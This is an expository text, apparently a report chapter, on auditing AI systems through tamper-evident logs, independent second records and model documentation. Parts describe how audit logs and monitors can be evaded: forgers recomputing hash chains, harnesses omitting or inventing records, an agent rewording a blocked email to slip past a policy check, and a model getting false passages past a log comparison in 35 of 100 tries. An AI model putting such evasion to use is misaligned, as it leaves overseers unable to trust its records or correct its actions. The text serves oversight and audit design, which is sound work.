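| Monitoring and incident response | Usage data; regular checks; signs of changing performance; when someone detected an incident | Who assessed the incident, on what evidence; what they decided; follow-up duties |

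Every event has the same core fields:

- an event ID and a timestamp
- the system, the actor (a person or a program) and the type of event
- the IDs of the model, the dataset and the deployment
- a "details" field for everything else
- two hashes that link the entry to the one before it, and optionally a signature.

An auditor can use the core fields to answer questions about versions and approvals, but none of them identifies an applicant or customer. To trace application 4471, the auditor needs its number in the details field. Ojewale and colleagues leave such additions to "profiles" for particular sectors. A profile can also set rules that software could check automatically, such as requiring an approval before every deployment.

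The prototype's forms ask the user to enter the name of the decision's owner, but a typed name is poor evidence of who was at the keyboard. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a logging design for AI agents, recommends that an approval carry a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action.

### A chain of three entries

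The store layer is append-only, so programs can add entries but are not supposed to change old ones. A company can implement this with database settings or write-once storage. Ojewale and colleagues add a hash chain so readers can check whether anyone bypassed those controls.

A cryptographic hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. The prototype uses SHA-256, which gives 64 characters. Anyone can compute the hash of a document, but nobody can feasibly find two different documents with the same hash. In a chain, each entry's hash covers both its own content and the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so the prototype uses the word "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash.

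A toy version is simple enough to work by hand. Multiply the score in the entry by 17, multiply the previous hash by 31, add the two and keep the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. Suppose the hiring tool scores three applicants 38, 64 and 55:

- Entry 1: 17 × 38 + 31 × 0 = 646, so the hash is 646.
- Entry 2: 17 × 64 + 31 × 646 = 21,114, so the hash is 114.
- Entry 3: 17 × 55 + 31 × 114 = 4,469, so the hash is 469.

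The second applicant scored 64, above the cut-off of 40, but got a rejection letter by mistake. To hide this, someone at the company changes the score in entry 2 to 36. An auditor who recalculates that entry's hash now gets 638, but the log still has 114, which reveals the edit. If the forger replaces 114 with 638, entry 3 fails the check, because its stored hash of 469 was calculated from 114, and recalculating it with 638 gives 713. The chain exposes deleted, inserted and reordered entries in the same way, unless the forger also recalculates the later hashes.

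But the forger can also replace 469 with 713. Every hash is then correct, so an auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong. The formula is public and involves no secret, so anyone who controls the whole log can recompute the hashes from the edited entry onwards. Replaying a chain on its own therefore cannot confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, although Ojewale and colleagues say that it does.

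Even a less thorough forger can tamper with the last entry undetected, because no later hash depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. Checking the chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the final entry both times. This 90 per cent detection rate offers little reassurance, since a forger can choose where to tamper.

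### A checkpoint in someone else's hands

Suppose the company had sent the last hash, 469, to its outside auditor on the evening of 3 March, before the edit. The forger could still rewrite the log, but the third entry would then have the hash 713, which would not match the auditor's record. To escape detection, the forger would need a false log that also ends in 469. Trial and error would soon find one here because the hashes have only three digits, but finding one is infeasible with SHA-256.

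This number is called a checkpoint or anchor. It reveals almost nothing about the applicants, so the auditor can hold it without holding the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what AI agents may do and lets the operator fetch the latest hash and store it elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that if a privileged user rewrites the entire record, only such an outside anchor can reveal the change.

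The company can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint. If it sends a checkpoint each evening, it can change that day's entries until then. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that if an agent produces one event per second and a checkpoint is made every 1,000 events, the window for rewriting is about 17 minutes.

A dishonest company might also keep two internally consistent logs, one for its auditor and one for the regulator. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten such forks. Neither the hash chain nor a further layer of hashing inside the company revealed any of them, but comparison with an outside anchor revealed all ten. This works only if the auditor and the regulator compare their logs with the same anchor. Crosby and Wallach reach a similar conclusion about untrusted log-keepers in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. In their design, auditors collect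 checkpoints from different sources and repeatedly demand proof that the checkpoints are consistent. They also note that tampering can't be detected if nobody ever examines the log.

Who should hold the checkpoint depends on who might later disagree. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audit, and that a company and an auditor who already trust the same outside service can use it. For disputes between organisations that have not agreed on an intermediary, they store checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They project a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks, with a checkpoint every 100 events. Recording a typical event took about 48 microseconds, so cost and speed seem unlikely to be the main obstacles.

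Before checkpoints became this easy, Schneier and Kelsey proposed a different solution for machines that are rarely online. The logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted machine and uses it to authenticate the first entry. After each entry, it derives a new key by a one-way process and destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon gets the noon key but cannot work backwards to forge the morning's entries. Entries written after the break-in are not protected. The method suits an honest company that fears hackers, but it is less helpful against the company itself, which could have kept a copy of the starting key.

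A checkpoint establishes what the log contained at a given moment, but not whether the entries were true. Zhao and colleagues point out that it cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

Hash chains can also conflict with privacy law, because deleting an applicant's data after the retention period would normally break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by hashing a digest of the data rather than the stored data. The operator can then erase the personal data and keep the digest, the decision and an intact chain. Whether that counts as erasure under EU data-protection law is less clear. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose design allows a similar kind of erasure, say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can still be linked to a person.

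### Signatures, timestamps and Merkle trees

A **digital signature** ties a message to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The idea comes from Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) and Rabin's *Digitalized Signatures* (1978). If each recruiter signs reviews with a personal key, the employer cannot easily invent a review in a recruiter's name. The signatures are much weaker evidence if the employer holds all the keys, because it can then edit an entry and sign it again.

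A **trusted timestamp** is evidence that a document existed before a particular time. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, modeled their approach on the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. They first considered having a time-stamping service keep a copy of each document, but this would sacrifice privacy and require a lot of storage. So the client sends only a hash, and the service adds the time and signs the result.

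The service might still lie about the time, so Haber and Stornetta put data from the preceding requests into each certificate. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it among certificates that other clients already hold. The only way left to cheat is to fabricate a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. The protocol now in common use, *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), is simpler and relies on a trusted third party.

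A timestamp gives only the latest date at which a document could have been written. If a recruiter's review dated 3 March has a June timestamp, the timestamp doesn't show that the review existed in March. The company should therefore get each entry timestamped as it is written, rather than waiting for an audit.

A **Merkle tree** lets someone check one entry without reading all the others. The usual citation is Merkle (1988), *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function*. With four entries, A to D, the system hashes each entry, then hashes the results for A and B together and the results for C and D together. It then hashes those two combined hashes into a single "root". Someone who has the root can check entry A with only two other values, the hash of B and the combined hash of C and D.

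Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) applied such trees to timestamps in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. Checking one of N documents takes about log₂ N further hashes, so checking one in a million takes about 20. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper, because libraries keep copies that nobody could quietly replace. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach produced a 3-kilobyte proof that a given event was present, where a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes. With a tree, the employer could prove to a rejected applicant that their record was in the log on 3 March without disclosing anyone else's.

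Hash chains and hash trees work well together. Bayer and colleagues imagined a company chaining its accounting records to lock in their order, then sending the final hash to an outside service that combines many companies' hashes in a tree.

### Using the trail: the bank's chatbot

In the use layer, an auditor first recomputes the hashes and checks any signatures. The auditor can then filter events by model, deployment or date, compare two versions, and export the relevant entries with their hashes. The system can also log these exports to record who looked at what.

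Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary bank that fine-tunes a commercial language model on old customer-service transcripts and its mortgage policies. The resulting assistant, BankGPT, answers mortgage questions, while loan officers keep authority over lending. Some months after launch, a customer follows BankGPT's advice, and the bank's underwriters find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. A loan officer passes on the complaint.

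The investigators search for all events involving the assistant around that date. They find which version was live, what data the bank had trained it on and how it had scored in testing. They also find the prompt template, the settings and which customer groups had access. The approvals and waivers record who authorised the launch and any later expansion, with their stated reasons. Without a trail, the bank might have to piece all this together from old emails and people's memories.

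The audit trail does not show why this customer got bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues say the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to find out. They accept this as a general limit of audit trails, which offer "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation".

Suppose the bank changed the prompt template on 2 June and the customer asked for advice on 5 June. The new template might explain the answer, but the product catalogue might also have changed that week, or the old template might have produced the same answer. The engineers could test the template's effect by putting the customer's question to the system many times with each template, keeping everything else fixed. They would need the text of the conversation, and by default the prototype's trail may hold little more than hashes of the request and response. The engineers could use a hash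 to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but they couldn't recover the conversation from it.

The order of entries can still help rule causes out. A template change on 7 June cannot explain advice from 5 June, as long as the timestamps are right. The order needs some care when several things happen at once, because a chain records events in the order the software wrote them, which may differ from their causal order. Bindschaedler and colleagues tag simultaneous events for this reason.

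### Logging agents

BankGPT only answers questions, but an AI agent also acts, so its log has to cover actions as well as text. Suppose the employer replaces its hiring tool with an agent that reads applications, sends the letters and asks another company's agent to check candidates' references. The auditor needs to know which tools the agent used and with what arguments, meaning the exact inputs it gave each tool, such as an email's recipients and text. An entry recording only that the agent used the email tool would be of little use, because it would look the same for one rejection letter as for four hundred.

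Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each action:

1. the tool and arguments that the model proposed
2. the rules that the software checked, and the result
3. any human approval, including what the approver saw on screen
4. the command that actually ran
5. its effects, such as a reply or an error
6. the documents and earlier results that the agent had used
7. the versions of the agent's software and tools
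8. who delegated the task, and with what authority.

Recording the proposed action separately from the executed one lets an investigator see whether the action changed in between, for example after a recruiter approved it. The design leaves out the model's reasoning because its format varies between providers, logging it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and providers may forbid customers to log it. Without the reasoning, this trail, too, mainly records what happened.

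The fixed fields also make searching easier. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one relevant safety check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, while a search of the structured fields returned only the right one. However, they planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and a mature logging product would probably have done better than the plain log.

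When a record is written also matters more for agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format in which each record must state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document without the status of a standard. It requires a refusal to be recorded before the action, because an entry written afterwards is no evidence that a check was in place to block the action. The label alone is weak evidence, since dishonest software could write "before" at any time. The draft also allows for an outside timestamp, which an auditor could compare with the time a mail carrier received the letter.

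Hand-offs between organisations are harder, because neither may want to show the other its log. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, the reference-checking agent would record who asked it to act, the hash of the request in the employer's log, and a signed token specifying what the employer had authorised. Ojewale and colleagues similarly propose "signed pointers", which identify an entry in another organisation's log and disclose only a few harmless fields.

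These links could also protect the logs. Once the reference-checking company has stored a hash from the employer's log, the employer cannot rewrite that entry without creating a mismatch with the stored hash. Schneier and Kelsey proposed doing this deliberately by having machines regularly exchange their latest hashes, so that a forger would have to alter several logs.

These techniques protect records of what an agent says just as well as records of what it does. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a hash-chained ledger of everything that passes between an agent's software and its model, kept outside that software and timestamped by a public service. An entry in the ledger is good evidence that the agent reported checking a candidate's references, but the auditor needs the referee's reply to find out whether the agent checked them.

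## Can an auditor trust records written by the party under audit?

A hash chain with an outside checkpoint protects a log against later edits, but the company still decides what goes into the log.

Financial auditors deal with the same problem. *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees company auditors in the United States, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. The PCAOB also requires auditors to confirm cash that third parties hold, for example by asking a bank for the company's balance, or to get reliable evidence directly from an outside source's records.

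An auditor of an AI agent often has no independent source to check the records against, such as the bank that can confirm a company's cash balance. The software that runs the agent usually writes the only detailed account of what the agent did.

### What a checkable claim contains

Zhao and colleagues begin with the claim because it determines which records matter. An auditable claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who wrote them, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim must identify the writers because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

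Most claims companies make about agents have the form "every action of this kind met the policy". The verdict on such a claim is "contradicted" if the records establish that one authentic action within its scope broke the policy. If the breach is an omission, such as a missing approval, the log that should hold the approval must be complete for the relevant period. The verdict is "supported" only if there is evidence that the records capture every action in scope and all of those actions conform. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the claim.

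The third verdict comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team. It proved that if the log format leaves out a field needed to decide whether a single action complied, nobody can decide from the log, however many events it holds. Zhao and colleagues give a practical example, a draft internet standard for agent identity whose minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A log could meet that minimum without recording whom the agent emailed.

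### One claim, five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues work through a constructed case in which a firm's agent reads one folder of documents, summarises them and emails documents to people. The firm says that "a person approves every external email".

That sentence names no policy, period or records, so they rewrite it to claim that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission issued by a separate program called an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out.

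This is narrower than what the firm originally said. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows one grant to cover several documents for the same recipient. Zhao and colleagues defend this over separate approval of each email because constant requests may lead people to approve without thinking, and an auditor can still check a grant for a defined batch.

Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent logs its actions, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, logs deliveries. The auditor's verdict depends on the evidence available.

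In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows the agent to email any address. It contains no emails, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

In State B, the server logged a user's approval of a grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March, and the gateway logged a delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash match across all three logs. This email met the policy, but the auditor must still match every other delivery in March before the records support the whole claim.

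**State C: a click without a grant.** On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address, and the gateway delivered it. The agent's log records that a user clicked to confirm in its chat window, but the log names no grant. The server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant covering the email. This contradicts the claim for the whole month. The user may well have meant to send the email, but P-7 requires a grant from the server, and the only record of the click comes from the agent's own interface.

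In **State D (lost log)**, the agent's entry for another email names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. A valid grant may have existed, so the auditor marks this email as undecidable rather than as a breach, and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

**State E: a valid log and an extra email.** The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent might have sent the fourth without logging it, the log might have dropped the entry, or a person might have used the account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the auditor can't say whether the agent broke the policy until another record identifies the sender.

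States D and E give firms an incentive to lose their logs, because a firm that loses them gets "undecidable" where a firm with good logs might get "contradicted". Reporting the lost logs as a separate finding weakens that incentive, but only if customers and regulators treat the finding as seriously as a breach.

### Two histories, one log

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor who reads only the audited party's records is never entitled to the verdict "supported". State E is one example of this general result.

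Suppose the agent's log for March lists two emails, A and B, both with valid grants. Consider two histories that would produce this log:

1. The agent sent A and B and nothing else. The claim is true.
2. The agent also sent a third email, C, without a grant and without logging it. The claim is false.

The log is the same in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never returns a wrong verdict must return "undecidable". The same reasoning applies to a log of ten thousand compliant emails, because the history could always include a violation that was not logged.

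Signatures and hash chains cannot reveal whether the company sent email C without logging it or never sent it, because the log contains only A and B in either case. A checkpoint held by an outside auditor does not help either, since the company would submit the same hash both times. These methods protect the integrity of existing entries but cannot establish that the log is complete.

A similar argument applies to approvals. If only the agent's software records that a person approved an email, the software could have written the same entry when nobody approved it.

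A gateway record would distinguish the two histories, because it would contain email C only in the second. If every external email must go through the gateway, the auditor can compare the two logs and look for emails that appear in only one of them.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. In State C, the gateway shows that the email was delivered, the agent's log shows that the agent sent it, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it. Every history that fits those records includes an email that broke the policy. Even if the auditor is missing half the records for March, nothing in them could make "every email complied" true.

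### What the argument assumes

The proof depends on four main assumptions. First, the audited party may omit actions from its log but never logs an action it did not take. Second, independent writers accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. Third, an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's owner. Fourth, a "complete" log holds every event of its kind for the period.

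If the audited party can also invent actions in its log, an auditor has even more reason not to rely on it, because more histories fit the same entries. But it also becomes harder to establish a contradiction. In State C, the gateway identifies only an account, and only the agent's own entry ties the email to the agent. If that entry could be false, somebody else might have sent the email.

Contradiction is also weaker evidence if the server sometimes fails to log a grant, because a missing grant then proves little and State C resembles State D. If people share passwords or leave sessions open, the server may log an approval under the name of someone who never saw the request, so an email could appear to comply when it did not.

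The assumption of independence deserves the most suspicion. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. That makes the logs independent enough for the firm's compliance department to check the team that runs the agent. A regulator who distrusts the whole firm should treat all three logs as the audited party's own, so the two-histories argument applies to all three together. The regulator would need evidence from outside the firm, such as records from the recipients' mail servers.

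A record's reliability also depends on how it reaches the auditor. Under a rule discussed by the PCAOB (2025), when a company passes on electronic information it received from an outside source, the auditor should evaluate whether the information is reliable, which includes understanding where the company got it. A mail carrier's count of letters is much better evidence if the carrier sends it directly to the auditor than if the employer forwards it in a spreadsheet.

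The proof also concerns certainty, which auditors do not normally demand. Zhao and colleagues leave out sampling and materiality, and an accountant giving reasonable assurance does not have to rule out every conceivable unlogged email. A company's log therefore still has some value as evidence, but confidence that a claim holds in every case has to come from another source, such as a gateway or a test of the logging software, and the auditor should be able to name that source.

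The method remains untested. Zhao and colleagues suggest planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the evidence and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

The email case is invented, but *Hearsay* provides measurements from real software. Dai, Yang and colleagues studied the harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and also writes the log of the run. They examined whether any of sixteen frameworks for building or running agents, mostly coding agents, kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

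None of the sixteen products kept an append-only log written independently of its own harness. Thirteen kept no append-only log, and in the other three the harness wrote the log. One of those three logs had a checksum, but the harness computed that too. A language model scored the products and had to quote a file and line number for each judgement. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. People who re-judged the disagreement sided with the first model. The sample excludes products without public source code, so some closed commercial product may do better.

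Next, the researchers gave one harness a hash chain over its own log and made it write false records in 28 test runs. In half the runs, the harness left out something the model had said, and in the other half it added something the model had never said. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times. This was predictable, since a chain covers whatever the harness writes, but it shows that a "tamper-evident" log can still be false.

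False records also arose without interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection in its record. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, the record lacked tool calls the model had made. Across those runs, 37 of 412 calls were missing.

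The harness had refused most of the missing calls, so they never ran, but omitting these attempts from the record can still matter in an audit. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and tries again. A log with only the second attempt looks like ordinary compliance, even though the agent may have been trying to get around the policy.

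Such gaps were uncommon. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. But a reader could not have identified the 33 from the records alone.

### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

To test whether an auditor could spot a false log by reading it, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks. They gave the records to three AI models from different companies and to a panel of people, and asked them what fault the agent had been trying to fix and whether anyone had altered the record.

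Readers could usually identify the fault from the record. The three models did so in 91, 81 and 74 per cent of runs, compared with at most 17 per cent when they saw only the finished code. Five people reading one record per task got 11 of 14 right by majority vote.

They were much worse at the second. The researchers used 115 pairs of records, each an original and a copy with one careful change.

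| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the largest share of false records (first column), but it also flagged about two in five of the clean ones. If an auditor had 1,000 records, 100 of them false, Gemini would flag 85 false records and 378 clean ones at these rates. Claude would flag 49 false records and 45 clean ones, and would miss 51 false records.

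The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and mark whether anything besides the agent's own words supported them. The share they marked as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that qualified under the researchers' rule, which was lenient because it counted tool output that the harness itself had recorded.

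The two-histories argument applies to newer models too. They may be better at catching careless forgeries, but if a log is internally consistent and leaves out an email, no reader has anything to compare it with.

### A second writer

A second writer is a party outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events, such as the gateway in the email case. Dai and colleagues built one for coding agents by placing recorders at two points that a harness can't bypass. One logged all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other logged the programs that ran and the files that changed. Software then compared this ledger with the harness's record to find possible omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and possible inventions, which appeared only in the harness's record.

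For the main test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of the records existed, then ran three harnesses 84 times with a model they had not used when developing the rules. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It also reported omissions in 15 of those clean records, where SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls. When the researchers added two more harnesses under the same rules, the totals became 116 of 122 alterations caught and no false alarms on 140 clean records.

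An earlier test shows why it was important to fix the rules in advance. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records at first, and one after the researchers added exceptions for harmless differences they had seen in the data.

Giving the ledger to the model readers hardly changed how often they named the fault. They were not asked to use it to look for alterations, so the detection results come only from the mechanical comparison.

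What the second writer can see also matters. In one experiment, the harness gave the model the same false test result that it put in its own log, so the record of model traffic contained the falsehood too. The other recorder had logged how the test program ended, which exposed all 11 false results, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

Some weaknesses remain. Another model, which knew the comparison rules, tried 100 times to get a false passage past them and succeeded 35 times. After a small repair to the rules, all 50 attempts in a second round failed. The researchers also had to assume that whoever ran the second writer was honest. To check this, they retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the main test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The tasks were all coding jobs of at most seven minutes, which are very different from handling a company's email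 for a year.

### What it costs, and what it misses

The computing overhead is small. In *Hearsay*, recording model traffic added about a millisecond to each call. The full ledger used 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked, though the researchers calculate that 1.08 times would be enough. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a program that checks each action before it runs and writes a signed record, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds the model typically takes to respond. But if the agent's operator runs that program, it is not the independent second writer that a suspicious outsider needs.

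Finding someone to do the job is harder. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent calls should each sign a receipt for what they received, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The agent's operator can't forge these receipts without a service's key. Creating one takes about 0.45 milliseconds. Figuera is frank about the gaps in the scheme:

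- An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt.
- A service can collude with the operator and sign something false.
- The public log might return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass every check.
- No services had adopted the scheme when Figuera wrote, and they have little reason to.

Other designs try to make omissions visible or impossible. In *HANSARD* (2026), independent recorders number the entries on each channel, so a missing entry 57 leaves a gap between 56 and 58. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a stricter design in which no action can take effect until the system has committed a log entry for it. Telling an agent to log its own actions is not enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. Both designs work only for actions that go through the controlled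 route, so the auditor has to establish separately that no other route exists.

Even if no single log is complete, an auditor may be able to estimate how much is missing. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) adapts capture-recapture, a method for estimating the size of a hidden population from incomplete lists. Suppose the hiring agent's log contains 80 letters and the mail carrier's log contains 90, with 72 in both. Then 8 letters appear only in the agent's log and 18 only in the carrier's. If letters go missing from the two logs independently, the estimated number missing from both is 8 × 18 / 72 = 2, for an estimated total of 100.

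Theodoro tested a version of this on a rig where logging components crashed and lost records. The 95 per cent interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. He had planned 300 runs, and if the 23 he set aside are counted as failures, the result is 269 of 300, which falls short of showing that the method met his 90 per cent target. One of the records was the final state of the system, such as the final contents of the database. Without that record, using only two logs that tended to fail at the same time, the interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs.

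The method can also fail without warning. In simulations where the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the final state could not reveal, the interval contained the true value only 19 per cent of the time. Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing letters, not whether a recruiter reviewed those two rejections, so the claim about every rejection would stay undecidable.

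For the hiring claim, the mail carrier is an obvious source for a second record of the letters, but recruiters review applications inside the company. The closest thing to an outside record of these reviews might come from a separate firm that runs the company's sign-in system, and it would show at most that a recruiter had opened the application. Each extra record also gives another party information about applicants. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting access and retention.

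### What the company's own log is still good for

Operator logs are still worth keeping because they contain the prompts, intermediate steps and tool choices that an outside receipt normally lacks. Figuera calls this information essential for debugging. The readers in *Hearsay* often missed alterations, but they could usually work out from the same records what had gone wrong in the code. An engineer fixing a fault mostly needs records that are accurate in the ordinary case, while an auditor also has to consider that someone may have had a reason to falsify them.

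A company's log can also be evidence against the company. If the hiring tool's records show that a rejection letter went out at 9:00 and the recruiter reviewed the application at 9:40, the auditor has strong evidence that the company broke its policy. The clocks could be wrong, and the auditor should check them, but the company had little reason to invent that entry.

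## Does the documentation describe the system in use?

An auditor can read the hiring tool's whole technical file and still not know whether it describes the version that scored applicants in March. Unlike a log, which records what a system did, documentation describes the system itself, including its data, design, tests and limits. It may omit half of what it should cover, or it may be complete but describe last year's version. The auditor therefore has to establish separately that the documentation exists, that it is complete and that it is accurate, with evidence for each.

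### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

The common documentation formats date from the late 2010s. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose and contents, how its creators collected and cleaned the data, which uses suit it and who maintains it. Model cards, proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues in 2019, describe a trained model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its performance, preferably broken down by group so that readers can see whether it does worse for older women, for example. FactSheets, proposed by IBM researchers the same year, covered AI services and borrowed from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard.

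A system card is supposed to cover the model and what surrounds it, such as filters and tools. In practice, AI companies use the name for the long safety testing reports they publish with major models. The EU's technical file overlaps with all of these documents, but the law sets its minimum contents and its main readers are the authorities. Developers write each of these documents about their own products.

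NIST is now trying to standardise the public versions. Its July 2026 draft, AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), sets out voluntary templates for documenting datasets and models. NIST intends to submit the text to the international standards process. It invited comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision it calls "possibly final".

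The model template has eight fields: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identity is mandatory. The document must contain enough information for a reader to tell whether a given model is the one it describes. A page that identified the model and gave no test results could therefore conform to the basic template. A stricter default profile adds some requirements, such as a short description and a version number for the document, but it only recommends evaluation results for models. The draft also recommends, but does not require, that the document be accurate and up to date.

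Identity is a good choice for the one mandatory field, since nobody can use a test result without knowing which model it belongs to. The default profile also has an optional field for a cryptographic signature of the model, which an auditor could use to check whether the model on the vendor's server is the documented one.

The larger gap is that NIST's draft counts only the architecture and parameters as the model. It leaves out the controls around the model, such as classifiers that screen its output. For the hiring tool, that excludes the cut-off score and the screen where recruiters review rejections. If the employer raised the cut-off from 40 to 60, far more applicants would get rejection letters, but the model documentation would still be correct.

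Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation practice for whole systems is less mature, and that they found no principled basis for choosing which components to include. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked for clearer system-level guidance in its comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST's reasons seem fair, but many safety claims depend on these controls, so an auditor will need a separate document for them.

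### How much do companies publish?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of completeness for large models. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each for a specific piece of information. The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

Companies disclosed least about training data, scoring an average of 15 per cent on the indicators for its size, composition and availability. Six companies earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, even though many of them publish a model card or technical report. Twelve of the 13 published results of capability tests, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to rerun them. Every company had a change log, but at least six did not disclose how they number and retire versions.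 Wan and colleagues warn that this can leave customers unsure whether they are using the correct version.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators are new and only nine are unchanged. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also depend partly on companies' effort, and rose by almost ten points on average after companies saw their first results and responded. The index covers flagship models from mid-2025, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

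Public documentation for AI agents has larger gaps on safety than on other subjects. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17 per cent. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 had no public information, or 56 per cent. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents. Nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The developers of those models do publish some tests, but the tests may not have covered the tools and permissions that an agent adds.

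Both indexes measure disclosure. Staufer and colleagues used public sources and did not test the agents, and the transparency index could give a false figure the same point as a true one. A document may also exist where an entry is blank. Amironesei and Dunietz expect internal documentation to be more thorough than the public version, and a regulator may receive a much fuller file. The indexes are therefore good evidence of what a customer or journalist can find out, but weak evidence about the technical files that authorities see.

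### When an old test result still counts

Even a complete and accurate document can go out of date. If the hiring tool's vendor runs a bias test and then changes the code that extracts job titles from CVs, the old result may no longer hold. Rerunning every test after every change is expensive, and some changes, such as correcting a typo in the manual, cannot affect a bias score. Teams therefore reuse old results when nothing relevant has changed, but to do this they have to know which changes are relevant.

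Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, worked out when reuse is safe and measured how often it goes wrong. In their scheme, each check, such as a bias test, produces a signed record containing the result and the hashes of the inputs. The record is valid evidence for a new release if it meets six conditions:

1. Someone whom the policy authorises to run that check signed the record.
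2. The terms of the check are unchanged: its declared inputs, the maximum age of a result and the authorised signers.
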